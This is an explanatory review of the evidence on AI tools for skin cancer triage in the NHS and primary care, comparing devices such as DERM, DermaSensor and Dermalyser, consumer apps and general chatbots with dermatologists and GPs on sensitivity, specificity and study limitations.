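MetaOptima's DermDx sorts dermoscopic images into low and high risk. A study of it, AI-SCSS, appeared in *Skin Health and Disease* in 2026. DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026), a notice from the manufacturer, reports that DermDx flagged 296 of 298 cancers among 1,024 lesions on an NHS suspected cancer pathway, a sensitivity of 99.3% (95% confidence interval roughly 97.6% to 99.9%).

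The notice does not give DermDx's specificity, but it can be estimated from the other figures at about 37%. DermDx rated 26.7% of the lesions, or about 273, as low risk. Two of those were cancers, so it correctly cleared about 271 of the 726 non-cancers.

At 6% prevalence, those rates would mean about 4 missed cancers and about 3,500 cleared lesions in every 10,000, compared with 23 and about 6,200 for DERM in the earlier example. The patients differed, and a more cautious threshold could produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show that DermDx is the better detector. In this study 29% of lesions were cancer, a far higher proportion than most urgent clinics see.

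DermEngine describes the study as blinded and "real-world". The Health Research Authority's *Artificial Intelligence Skin Cancer Screening Study (AI-SCSS)*, the official register entry, describes it as a retrospective study of consecutive patients. The researchers ran the software on images from past referrals, so no patient's care depended on the result. DermEngine gives no accuracy figure for dermatologists on the same lesions and names no funder. The register lists Royal Cornwall Hospital Trust as the sponsor, which means the trust took legal responsibility for the research but did not necessarily fund it.

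### Other tools and newer models

Reviews often discuss Moleanalyzer Pro, from the German company FotoFinder, alongside DERM, but the two have different uses. Moleanalyzer Pro gives a lesion a score between 0 and 1, which a dermatologist seeing the patient in person can use when deciding whether to remove a mole. Walton and colleagues found two studies good enough for full analysis. In these, Moleanalyzer Pro had lower sensitivity for melanoma than face-to-face dermatologists and higher specificity. That trade-off could help a dermatologist avoid unnecessary surgery, but it is wrong for software used to decide who sees a dermatologist.

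Skin Analytics has also tested DERM+. HealthDay's *AAD: AI-Based Medical Device Has High Accuracy for Skin Cancer* (2026) describes a prospective, multicentre study of lesions that doctors had already selected for biopsy. Dermsquared (2026) reports sensitivities of 93.7% for melanoma, 100% for SCC and 99.2% for BCC. Because all the lesions went to a pathologist, the reference standard was stronger than in DERM-003 or DERM-005. But the study had no dermatologist arm, and lesions chosen for biopsy are not typical of a GP's referrals.

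In a study by Anriot and colleagues, a newer AI model outperformed less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists (LaGrego, 2026, *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*). It was a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to Dermatology Times, it did particularly well when it only had to separate benign lesions from malignant ones, which is the decision that matters most in triage.

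### How accurate teledermatology is without AI

Whether AI triage is safe enough depends partly on how accurate the dermatologists it would replace are, and estimates of their accuracy vary widely. The 94.9% sensitivity comes from a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Eid, Elaribi and colleagues (2026) quote it with a specificity of 84.3% in *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals*.

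López-Pardo Rico, Ginarte Val and colleagues (2025), in *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma*, found sensitivities for melanoma from 6.8% to 100% and specificities from 30.4% to 99.5%. The 6.8% comes from an automated phone app, not from dermatologists. Excluding the apps, the lowest sensitivity in the review is 66.7%, from a study in which dermatologists saw ordinary photographs without dermoscopy.

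The 66.7% sensitivity is the share of melanomas for which the dermatologist's first diagnosis was melanoma. When the researchers also accepted melanoma as one of several possible diagnoses, sensitivity rose to 93.3%. The higher figure is more useful for triage, since a dermatologist who lists melanoma as a possibility is unlikely to discharge the patient.

A dermatologist's measured accuracy depends as much on caution as on skill. In another study in the review, a dermatologist working from ordinary photographs recognised 98.1% of melanomas but correctly ruled out melanoma in only 30.4% of the other lesions. Dermoscopic images generally improved the results. A large New Zealand service that used them reached 96% sensitivity and 62% specificity, and Estonia's national programme exceeded 90% on both.

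Findings are similar for other skin cancers. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2024 review that found teledermatology broadly comparable with face-to-face assessment, though often less accurate. Image quality, the patient's history and dermoscopy all affected accuracy. Martyin, Meznerics and colleagues (2026) were more favourable, describing teledermatology as a reliable alternative to in-person care, including for skin cancer screening.

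Established services report very few missed melanomas. Mederle, Fericean and colleagues (2025), in *Teledermatology and Teledermoscopy for Melanoma Care Pathways*, describe a Swedish county where dermatologists correctly handled 94 of 95 melanomas from images. The New Zealand service missed about 1.2%. Neither service did long-term checks on whether patients with missed melanomas developed advanced disease, and many teledermatology studies lack pathology for the lesions that dermatologists cleared. The dermatologists' figures therefore have the same verification bias as the AI figures.

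Marsden and colleagues suggest that their dermatologists did unusually well because Chelsea and Westminster had run its teledermatology service since 2017. A hospital with an experienced team may therefore lose some accuracy by switching to software, while a hospital whose reviewers have poor images and little training may gain. Neither hospital could predict the effect of switching from a national average of dermatologists' accuracy.

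### Whether similar accuracy means equal safety

Researchers often call AI and dermatologists "comparable" when they find no statistically significant difference between them, but a small study may include too few cancers to detect a difference. At the live-service setting in DERM-005, DERM missed four cancers and the dermatologists missed two. They disagreed on two to six cancers, depending on how many both missed. If both were equally good at finding cancer, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven at least half the time. The result is compatible with DERM being as sensitive as the dermatologists or clearly less sensitive.

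DERM's sensitivity for melanoma is even less certain. It flagged all eight melanomas at the live-service setting, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 100%.

A stronger test would be a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide in advance how many extra missed cancers would be acceptable and then try to show that the true difference is smaller. DERM-005 had a non-inferiority test for specificity, with a margin of one percentage point, but not for sensitivity. DERM-003 had no non-inferiority test against clinicians.

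Such a trial would need many more cancers. If the software and the dermatologists are equally sensitive and disagree about 6% of cancers, researchers would need about 250 cancers to have a 90% chance of ruling out a five-percentage-point deficit in sensitivity. Ruling out a three-point deficit would take about 700. At the 8.5% prevalence in DERM-005, that would mean including more than 8,000 lesions. The DERM-005 researchers had expected about 31% of lesions to be cancer, so they had far fewer cancers than planned.

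In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 prospective studies with more than 2,500 participants and concluded that AI and dermatologists performed comparably. The dermatologists had an average sensitivity of 78.6% for melanoma and an average specificity of 75.3%. Nine of the studies included only lesions that were pigmented or already suspicious. This left out many of the harmless lesions that a clinic normally sees, which limits how well the pooled results apply to routine practice.

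Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues averaged the results within each group, so a study with 26 melanomas counted as much as one with 653. Only five studies reported results for AI alone, and four of the ten AI results came from one study, the Birmingham and West Suffolk record of DERM. The review accepted only studies with at least 20 melanomas, which would have excluded DERM-003, with 16, and DERM-005, with 8.

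Neither DERM study was a prespecified test of the exact system a hospital would buy today. In DERM-003, the thresholds were set before the analysis but differed from those in live use. In DERM-005, the live-service thresholds were applied afterwards. Both studies used software older than the current version 5.0, and their lead author, Helen Marsden, works for Skin Analytics. Her papers report most of these weaknesses, including the missed targets, but no independent team has yet run a paired study of DERM large enough to compare missed cancers.

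### Cancers among the excluded lesions

The two DERM studies excluded lesions that were too large for the lens or that lay on scars, tattoos or hair-bearing skin. Such exclusions matter more when the excluded lesions differ from the rest, as they did in DERM-005. The main analysis omitted 78 of the 867 lesions recruited. Marsden and colleagues report that three melanomas and four SCCs were ineligible because they were too large, lay on a scar or had no usable image.

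Those seven made up a quarter of the 28 melanomas and SCCs that patients brought to the study. Melanoma and SCC accounted for about 9% of the excluded lesions, compared with 2.7% of those in the analysis. DERM's sensitivity of 94.0% was therefore measured after many of the dangerous cancers had been excluded. Some other DERM studies excluded a larger share, up to 27.4% of participants.

The comparison with dermatologists is still fair because both sets of results cover the same remaining lesions, but it doesn't extend to lesions that only a dermatologist can assess. In a live service, patients with those lesions should go straight to a clinician, so the exclusion protects them as long as staff notice that the lesion is ineligible. The danger is that someone photographs an ineligible lesion anyway, because the studies include no estimate of how DERM would classify it.

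Local services may exclude more than the studies did. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, a study of DERM at a hospital in north-west England, lists patients with four or more lesions and any lesion over 2.3 cm as ineligible. The study also excluded ulcerated lesions, although ulceration can be a sign of cancer.

A further filter in DERM-003 worked in the opposite direction, because dermatologists chose which lesions to enter and, as Marsden and colleagues acknowledge, may have left out some that were clearly benign. DERM would probably have cleared many of those, so its specificity in an ordinary queue could be higher than 45%.

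### Darker skin

There is too little evidence to estimate how many cancers DERM misses on darker skin. Researchers usually describe skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale skin that always burns) to type VI (the darkest). Types V and VI correspond roughly to brown and black skin.

| | DERM-003 | DERM-005 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 544 | 622 |
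| Types IV to VI | 12 (2.2%) | 25 (4.0%) |
| Types V and VI | 5 | 13 |
| Cancers in types V and VI | 0 | 0 |

Together the studies had 1,166 patients, of whom 18 had type V or VI skin. None of the 18 had cancer, so sensitivity cannot be calculated for them. Marsden and colleagues found no significant effect of skin type on accuracy in DERM-003, but that finding gives no reassurance about missed cancers for these skin types.

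Recruiting in a diverse city did not solve the problem either. Chelsea and Westminster serves a population demographically close to the London average, yet 89% of the patients in DERM-005 were white and eight were Black. The north-west England study recorded 16 Asian and 4 African entries among 1,230 lesions. Thomas and colleagues included patients of all six skin types in Birmingham and West Suffolk, but that does not mean there were enough cancers in each type.

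Skin Analytics has reported no missed cancers among patients with darker skin in its own data, but this means little when the number of cancers is small. A test that misses one cancer in five would still find all of the first ten about 11% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, a company would need 59 cancers in a row without a miss.

Collecting 59 cancers would take a long time. According to Marsden and colleagues, under 0.5% of UK skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients, so finding 59 would require a total of roughly 12,000 or more. If the more than 25,000 cancers in DERM's data followed the national pattern, about 125 at most would be in these patients. That might be enough for a rough overall figure, but not for separate figures for melanoma and SCC. Ethnicity is also only a loose guide to skin type, since many Asian patients have type III or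 IV skin.

A record of no missed cancers also depends on someone finding any that the software missed. Marsden and colleagues note that skin cancer in these patients is often found late or missed by doctors. If DERM and a dermatologist both mistook the same melanoma for a harmless lesion, the company's data would show no error until the patient came back.

False alarms would be easier to study, because researchers need only harmless lesions, which are common, but eighteen patients are too few even for that. Marsden and colleagues argue that only data from live services can include enough people with darker skin. Skin Analytics lists a multicentre study across darker skin tones among its research. For now, the NHS requires a clinician to review the images of patients with darker skin.

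More data of this kind would still not cover the palms and soles, which DERM's instructions exclude. DERM-003 included three lesions on palms or soles and DERM-005 included five. Sending a patient with a dark patch on the sole directly to a clinician is safer than relying on software that has barely been tested there. But because Black and Asian patients are more likely to have lesions in these places, they are less likely to benefit from any time the software saves.

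## AI before referral: GP devices, phone apps and chatbots

GPs already suspected cancer in the DERM-005 patients, as they do in most patients whose lesions DERM assesses in the NHS. A tool used before referral affects whether patients are referred at all. According to *Dermoscopy use in UK primary care*, more than 84% of melanoma patients in England first go to primary care, so the value of such a tool depends largely on what GPs miss without it.

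### How well GPs recognise skin cancer

In a 2024 *JAMA Dermatology* paper, Chen and colleagues combined 100 studies of doctors diagnosing skin lesions (summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Skin cancer diagnosis accuracy varies by physician*). Primary care doctors using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 49.5% for melanoma and a specificity of 91.3%, according to Practical Dermatology's *Dermoscopy Raises Diagnostic Odds for Melanoma Accuracy*. Experienced dermatologists had 85.7% and 81.3%. At those rates, primary care doctors would wrongly suspect melanoma in about 9 of every 100 lesions that aren't melanoma, and dermatologists in about 19, so part of the gap in sensitivity comes from primary care doctors naming melanoma less readily. Giving GPs a dermoscope doesn't close the gap, and Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues (2019) warn in *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary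 care* that clinicians without training may do no better with one than with the naked eye.

Other estimates vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* (Górecki, Tatka and Brusey, 2025) puts generalists' sensitivity for melanoma at 64.6% and their specificity at 72.8%. In an older British study, *Recognition of skin malignancy by general practitioners*, GPs missed a third of the skin cancers, including both melanomas. The same paper cites a sensitivity of 57% for any skin cancer among US primary care clinicians and 91% among Australian GPs.

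These figures mostly measure whether a doctor recognised the cancer, and a GP doesn't have to recognise a melanoma to refer it. The British researchers accepted that all the cancers their GPs missed might have been referred in ordinary practice. Chen said the results need not decide which doctor a worried patient sees first, according to the University of Washington's *Who will you contact about that worrisome skin lesion?*

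GPs refer many harmless lesions because they are unsure which ones are cancer. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy and Challenges of the Two-Week Wait Referral Pathway* reports an audit of one English practice with 17,000 patients, where 13% of suspected skin cancer referrals turned out to be cancer, against a local standard of 50%. To meet that standard, the practice would have had to stop referring most of the lesions it was unsure about, some of which would probably have been cancers.

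### Melanomas outside the urgent pathway

Published estimates of the share of melanomas diagnosed without an urgent cancer referral vary from about 23% to 48%, mainly because they count different things. The clearest source is the national cancer registry. van Bodegraven, Vernon and colleagues (2023), in *‘Get Data Out’ Skin*, found that 62.9% of common melanomas diagnosed in England in 2018 came through the urgent pathway and 22.7% through another kind of GP referral. A further 7.3% came by other routes, such as emergency admission or a different hospital clinic, and the route was unknown for 7.1%.

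Thomas and colleagues put the share at about 25%, counting routine referrals and follow-up appointments. In its 2024 white paper for NHS England, the consultancy Edge Health gives 23% for routine GP referrals alone and 37% for every route except the urgent pathway. The 37% matches the sum of the registry's three remaining groups, including the unknowns. Edge Health adds that the 37% may have risen to 48%, based on data the registry had not validated. Skin Analytics' summary of the white paper calls the 48% "routine referrals", which makes routine GP referrals look about twice as common as the validated 23%.

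The 22.7% includes some referrals that the GP marked as urgent, because the NHS definitions in *Routes to diagnosis* count any GP referral outside the urgent cancer pathway. In 2013 the share was 29%, according to Pulse's *GPs urged to refer more suspected skin cancers urgently*.

Patients on the routine list still see a dermatologist, but Edge Health put their average wait at 17 weeks in April 2024. The very old are among the patients most likely to miss the urgent pathway. Among people with early melanoma of the head, face or scalp, 44.2% of those over 80 came through the urgent pathway, compared with 65.8% of those aged 25 to 59. Of patients with acral melanoma, which grows on the palms or soles or under the nails, 56.0% came through the urgent pathway.

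These figures don't measure how often GPs send patients with melanoma home without a referral. If a GP reassures a patient in March and refers the same patient urgently in September, the registry records an urgent referral. A routine referral can also be a partial success, because the GP was unsure enough to ask for a specialist's opinion. A device in the surgery might therefore help by prompting a referral that would not have happened or by making a routine one urgent.

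### What a wrong answer does before referral

If a device labels a melanoma harmless and the GP accepts the result, no specialist sees the lesion. The mistake goes uncorrected until the patient comes back or sees another doctor. A false alarm adds a patient to the urgent queue, which triage software in hospitals is meant to shorten.

The device's own accuracy doesn't determine how often either happens, because the GP also has an opinion. Take an imaginary GP who would refer 80 of 100 cancers and 200 of 1,000 harmless lesions, and a device that flags 95 of the cancers and 700 of the harmless lesions. If their errors are unrelated, the results depend on how the GP uses the device:

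| The GP refers | Cancers referred (of 100) | Harmless lesions referred (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| On their own judgement | 80 | 200 |
| Whenever the device flags the lesion | 95 | 700 |
| If either the GP or the device is suspicious | 99 | 760 |
| Only if both are suspicious | 76 | 140 |

In the last row, the GP misses more cancers with the device than without it, even though the device is more sensitive than the GP. In practice their errors would overlap, because both can miss a melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole, so the gains and losses in the last two rows would be smaller.

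English GPs have tried one such aid, MoleMate, in a randomised trial. It combined a skin-imaging technique with a scoring rule for primary care. *Dermoscopy use in UK primary care* reports that MoleMate was as accurate as routine care but increased the number of referrals.

### DermaSensor

DermaSensor uses elastic scattering spectroscopy, which analyses scattered light rather than a photograph. The doctor holds the tip of the device against the lesion, and it sends light into the skin. Cells and the structures inside them scatter the light, and the light that returns depends on their size and arrangement, which differ between cancerous and healthy tissue. An algorithm trained on lesions with known diagnoses then gives a result of "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". An "Investigate Further" result comes with a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the reading resembles cancer.

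The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device in 2024. According to the indication quoted in NHS England's white paper, it is for lesions suggestive of melanoma, BCC or SCC in patients aged 40 and over, and its result is meant to help the doctor decide whether to refer. The doctor therefore has to find a lesion suspicious before using the device. Tools for specialists fall into a separate US category. In an order that took effect in April, the FDA (2026) moved certain melanoma-detection devices to a lower risk class, for use by "physicians trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer".

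In June, DermaSensor (2026) announced European Class IIb certification and a feasibility study with the NHS of GPs using AI to assess skin lesions. The company says US providers already use its devices on thousands of patients a month.

In *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage*, Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the device on 150 patients who had come to three US dermatology offices about a spot that worried them. The dermatologists decided what to do without knowing the device's result. Of the 150 lesions, 22 were cancers: 3 melanomas, 9 BCCs and 10 SCCs. The researchers also calculated what would happen if doctors ignored the lower scores.

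| What counts as a flag | Cancers flagged (of 22) | Melanomas flagged (of 3) | Non-cancers cleared (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any "Investigate Further" result | 22 | 3 | 12 |
| A score of 3 or more | 22 | 3 | 28 |
| A score of 7 or more | 19 | 2 | 86 |

At its normal setting the device missed no cancers, but it flagged 138 of the 150 lesions. Cancer made up 14.7% of all the lesions and 15.9% of the flagged ones, so a flag barely changed the probability of cancer. A clear result was more informative, but only 12 lesions got one. The reported NPV of 100% is based on those 12 lesions, and its 95% confidence interval starts at about 74%. The interval for sensitivity runs from about 85% to 100%.

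Some of the false alarms were useful. The device flagged all 15 actinic keratoses, and the dermatologists biopsied or treated 59.5% of the non-cancers it flagged. They offered only reassurance or monitoring for the rest, about 47 lesions. They made the same decision for 53 lesions in total, so the device cleared only about 6 of those 53.

The patients chose these lesions themselves, and some were as young as 22, so the study went beyond the US indication. A GP who used the device only on suspicious lesions in older patients might see different results. But the device's AUROC was 0.79, the same as in an earlier validation study in primary care, which suggests that it was not unusually bad at separating cancers from other lesions here. Ignoring scores below 7 cleared two-thirds of the harmless lesions but missed one of the three melanomas. Ignoring only scores of 1 and 2 missed no cancers,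 but the study included only 22, too few to show that this would be safe.

### Dermalyser

Dermalyser is a Swedish phone app that analyses a dermoscopic image and tells the doctor whether there is evidence of melanoma. It doesn't look for other skin cancers. Papachristou, Söderholm and colleagues (2024) tested it at 36 primary care centres in Sweden in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support*. Doctors used it on 253 lesions that they suspected, at least slightly, of being melanoma. Twenty-one were melanomas, of which 11 were invasive and 10 were in situ (confined to the top layer of the skin).

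The app flagged 20 of the 21 melanomas (95.2% sensitivity) and cleared about 196 of the other 232 lesions (84.5% specificity). It did best on invasive melanomas, with 100% sensitivity and 92.6% specificity. Because there were so few melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for overall sensitivity is wide, from about 76% to almost 100%. Papachristou and colleagues call their figures the "maximum" sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that they picked the best threshold after seeing the results. A threshold fixed in advance would probably do a little worse.

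Every lesion went on to surgery or a dermatologist, whatever the app's result. This protected the patients and reduced verification bias. However, the doctors never had to act on the result, so the study measured the app's accuracy and not its effect on referrals. If they had followed it, they would have sent on about 56 lesions instead of 253, and one patient with melanoma would not have been referred. Swedish GPs might not have referred or removed all 253 outside a trial, so the real reduction could be smaller.

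Papachristou co-founded the product, according to the conflict-of-interest statement reproduced by ReachMD. The funding came from a Swedish regional authority and a publicly backed research programme. Linköping University (2024) says the researchers plan a larger study in several countries, comparing primary care with and without the app. That design could show whether GPs with the app refer more melanomas or fewer harmless moles. The manufacturer already has European certification and expects to launch in the US in 2027, Dermatology Times reports.

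### DERM Zero

DERM Zero applies the technology behind DERM to photographs taken with an ordinary phone, without a dermoscopic lens. It holds a European CE mark in Class III, the highest risk class for medical devices, and Skin Analytics says this allows it to assess lesions without a clinician reviewing the result. Patients get access through a healthcare provider, for example in a GP surgery or pharmacy. According to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care*, the software works on 33 phone models and either recommends that the provider refer the patient or indicates that the patient needs no further action.

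A false negative is hardest to correct when the AI check takes place in a pharmacy, because a person with a melanoma who gets a "no further action" result may never show it to a doctor. When DERM discharges someone from the NHS urgent pathway, a GP has at least already examined the lesion.

The June announcement included no accuracy figures for DERM Zero. Skin Analytics says that DERM performs at least as well as a dermatologist seeing the patient in person, but the evidence it cites comes from hospital pathways that used dermoscopic images. Its unpublished data for DERM 5.0 are closer to this use, because the software assessed ordinary photographs alone. It cleared 51% of benign lesions. If DERM Zero did the same, about half of the people with a harmless spot would be advised to see a specialist. Certification allows the company to sell the product for this purpose in the EU, but measuring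 how many cancers it misses in pharmacies or GP surgeries would require a study that follows up the people it clears there.

### Apps for the public

Anyone can download a skin-checking app, and most of these apps have far less supporting evidence than the GP devices. In a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026, Northwestern Medicine researchers tested ten apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None met the benchmarks for both detecting possible cancers and ruling out harmless lesions, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026).

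Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not work on the study, told ABC that one app had missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. That is too many to blame on bad luck, because even an app that caught only one melanoma in six would miss 20 in a row less than 3% of the time. An app can also fail by calling nearly everything cancer.

An earlier analysis of 43 apps, cited by Thomas and colleagues, found an average sensitivity of 28% for melanoma and an average specificity of 81%. The average app therefore missed 72% of melanomas and flagged 19% of other lesions, so a warning was weak evidence of melanoma and a clear result was even weaker evidence against it.

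European certification alone doesn't separate good apps from bad ones, because its classes differ so much. NHS England's 2024 white paper lists SkinVision, an app for adults to use on their own phones, in Class I, the lowest class. The app's intended-use statement says it does not diagnose skin cancer, but users may still treat its result as a diagnosis.

An app's effect also depends on what its user would have done otherwise. One patient interviewed for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies* said that people already diagnose themselves with Google and could use something more accurate. Even a mediocre app might prompt someone who would have ignored a changing mole to visit the GP, but a false "low risk" result could delay the diagnosis of someone who was about to book an appointment.

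### A specialist model against doctors

The study by Anriot and colleagues gives some idea of what better software might offer doctors with little dermoscopy training. LaGrego reports that 652 physicians took an online test drawn from 1,117 cases, choosing among nine diagnostic categories. The cases deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and images of uneven quality.

| | Correct diagnoses |
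|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient data | 66.3% |

PanDerm, a foundation model for dermatology, outperformed doctors with under three years of experience and matched those with three to ten years when given only dermoscopic images. It performed worse when given more information, although a doctor would expect the patient's history to help.

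On the simpler task of separating benign from malignant lesions, PanDerm had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, compared with their 0.65. These figures imply that PanDerm's sensitivity was only about 70%; the most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. A tool that missed three cancers in ten would be unsafe for deciding who sees a specialist, even if it rarely flagged a harmless lesion. PanDerm's AUROC of 0.91 suggests that a lower threshold could catch more cancers while still clearing many harmless lesions.

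### General chatbots

People can also show a photograph of a mole to a general-purpose chatbot. In October, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two of the leading ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026). He gave them an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image of each of 200 lesions and asked them to choose among six diagnoses. He compared them with Inception v3, a small image-recognition network that Google published in 2015. Lynch had trained it further for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images, which excluded the test lesions and any other images of the same patients.

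| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| BCC | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| SCC, including Bowen's disease | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Ordinary mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All correct | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The small network's overall lead of 40 lesions is too large to be due to chance, but on melanoma it led Claude Fable 5.1 by only two lesions and GPT-6 Astra by five. All three correctly diagnosed fewer than half of the melanomas. Both chatbots mistook one thin melanoma on the ear for a seborrhoeic keratosis and said the patient could be discharged, while the network diagnosed it correctly.

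For triage, the kind of mistake matters more than the number of correct diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra identified 8 of the 30 melanomas correctly and called another 14 BCC, so it labelled at least 22 as some form of cancer. Someone who believed a BCC label would still see a doctor, though perhaps less urgently. The network labelled 14 of the melanomas as harmless (8 as moles and 6 as seborrhoeic keratoses). If a GP acted only on the first diagnosis, the network, despite its better score, would be more dangerous for melanoma than GPT-6 Astra. A developer could reduce that danger by giving melanoma its own low threshold, as DERM does, instead of using the most likely diagnosis.

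GPT-6 Astra's caution led it to label 75 lesions as BCC when only 25 were, and to recognise fewer than a third of the harmless lesions. Claude Fable 5.1 overdiagnosed actinic keratosis, naming it 53 times when there were 20 cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so Lynch's figures don't cover their latest models. The comparison still shows that a strong general model can be worse at a narrow visual task than a small, old network trained for it.

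### Why biopsied lesions are harder

Pathologists had examined all 200 of Lynch's lesions, which gave him a reliable reference standard but an unusual set of harmless lesions. Lynch points out that a mole is cut out because it worried a clinician. The moles and warty growths that a GP recognises as harmless at a glance never reach a pathologist, so they were missing from the test. DERM's specificity also fell in DERM-003 when the researchers counted only biopsied lesions.

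Dermatologists biopsied 66 of the 150 lesions in Jaklitsch and colleagues' study, so a dataset limited to biopsied lesions would have excluded the other 84, including every lesion that needed only reassurance. Requiring a biopsy also changes the mix of lesions. Half of the lesions in Lynch's study were cancers or pre-cancers, a far higher share than a GP sees among the spots that patients ask about.

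The effect on sensitivity is less clear, because such datasets lack the cancers that doctors mistook for something harmless. GPs may need the most help with these cancers, and software could find them difficult too.

Chatbot users at home with only a phone would also have less informative images. Lynch supplied a dermoscopic view of every lesion, and his network relied mostly on that view. Home users would probably be asking about easier lesions, but Lynch's test cannot show how far that would offset the poorer images.

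## What hospitals found after switching AI on

In DERM-003 and DERM-005, the software's result did not affect any patient's care. Once a hospital adds DERM to its urgent pathway, the result helps decide who sees a dermatologist. Records from these hospitals cover far more lesions than the paired studies, and ordinary clinic staff take the photographs. But the records are weaker evidence on missed cancers, because most discharged patients have no further test.

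### Birmingham and West Suffolk

Thomas and colleagues collected early results from July 2021 to October 2022 at University Hospitals Birmingham, a large city trust, and West Suffolk, a smaller and mostly rural one. If DERM classed all of a patient's lesions as benign, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed the case within 48 hours and could keep the patient on the pathway. A hospital dermatologist then reviewed everyone who remained on it.

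The accuracy figures cover the 8,571 lesions that had a final diagnosis. Skin Analytics replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022.

| | Cancers labelled as cancer | Melanomas labelled as melanoma | Benign lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, version A | 722 of 752 (96.0%) | 133 of 140 (95.0%) | 1,408 of 2,851 (49.4%) |
| West Suffolk, version A | 149 of 150 (99.3%) | 32 of 33 (97.0%) | 153 of 376 (40.7%) |
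| Birmingham, version B | 178 of 180 (98.9%) | 58 of 58 (100%) | 1,333 of 1,815 (73.4%) |
| West Suffolk, version B | 68 of 68 (100%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 276 of 394 (70.1%) |

Only version B reached a specificity of 70% to 73%. Version A cleared fewer than half of the benign lesions, so it saved much less work. Version B assessed fewer cancers, so its sensitivity is less certain. It labelled all 76 melanomas correctly, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to about 95%.

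Nineteen of the cancers were rare types that DERM has no class for. It labelled 16 of them as melanoma or SCC, so those patients would have seen a dermatologist anyway. Version A labelled the other three benign. These were two melanoma deposits under the skin that had not changed the skin's surface, and a lymphoma with surface changes.

The record also includes early evidence of how DERM performs on darker skin. Ninety-four lesions on skin types V and VI had a final diagnosis, including one BCC, which DERM referred. DERM cleared only 39 of the 88 benign lesions (44%). At the rates for all patients, allowing for which version assessed each lesion, it would have cleared about 58. This suggests that DERM raises more false alarms on darker skin, though the numbers are small and provide almost no evidence about missed cancers.

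For most harmless lesions, the final diagnosis was the opinion of a dermatologist who could see DERM's result before giving it. If that result swayed the dermatologists, DERM would look more accurate than it was. Thomas and colleagues think this unlikely, because doctors tend to be sceptical of AI and because the second readers were looking for its mistakes.

Doctors in the pathway also made mistakes. Before July 2021, four lesions in Birmingham (two melanomas and two BCCs) were found to be cancer only on their second time through the pathway. DERM had not cleared any of them. On the first visit it had either sent the lesion to the hospital's dermatologists or not assessed it, so the error apparently came later.

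Skin Analytics funded the study and took part in its design, its analysis and the decision to publish. Three of the six authors worked for the company and the other three advised it.

### The company's monitoring data

Skin Analytics has since published results from a much larger group of patients, covering December 2023 to November 2025.

| | Number with a confirmed diagnosis | Flagged by DERM | Target |
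|---|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 9,742 | 98% | none given |
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 97% | 95% |
| Invasive melanoma only | 1,041 | 98% | 95% |
| SCC | 2,334 | 98% | 95% |
| BCC | 5,420 | 98% | 90% |

With this many cancers, chance is no longer the main worry about these figures. DERM's sensitivity for melanoma is clearly above the 95% target among the melanomas the company knows about. At 97% sensitivity, DERM still failed to flag about 57 melanomas in two years. The company's table does not show how many of those patients were discharged and how many a second reader caught.

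A bigger weakness is that the company does not learn what happened to every lesion. Earlier monitoring data put sensitivity at 97% for all cancers and 95% for melanoma, but only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions (32%) had a final outcome. Because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, cancers the software missed are more likely to lack an outcome than those it caught.

The same problem affects the negative predictive value (NPV). *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a company poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports an NPV of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. At 99.5%, one in 200 cleared lesions is a skin cancer.

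NHS England's white paper reports a negative predictive value for melanoma of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists. On these figures, about 2 in every 1,000 lesions cleared by DERM would be melanomas, compared with about 11 in every 1,000 cleared by dermatologists. However, the two figures come from different kinds of data. Edge Health based DERM's figure on 33,693 lesions from live services, 835 of them melanomas, and the dermatologists' figure on published studies.

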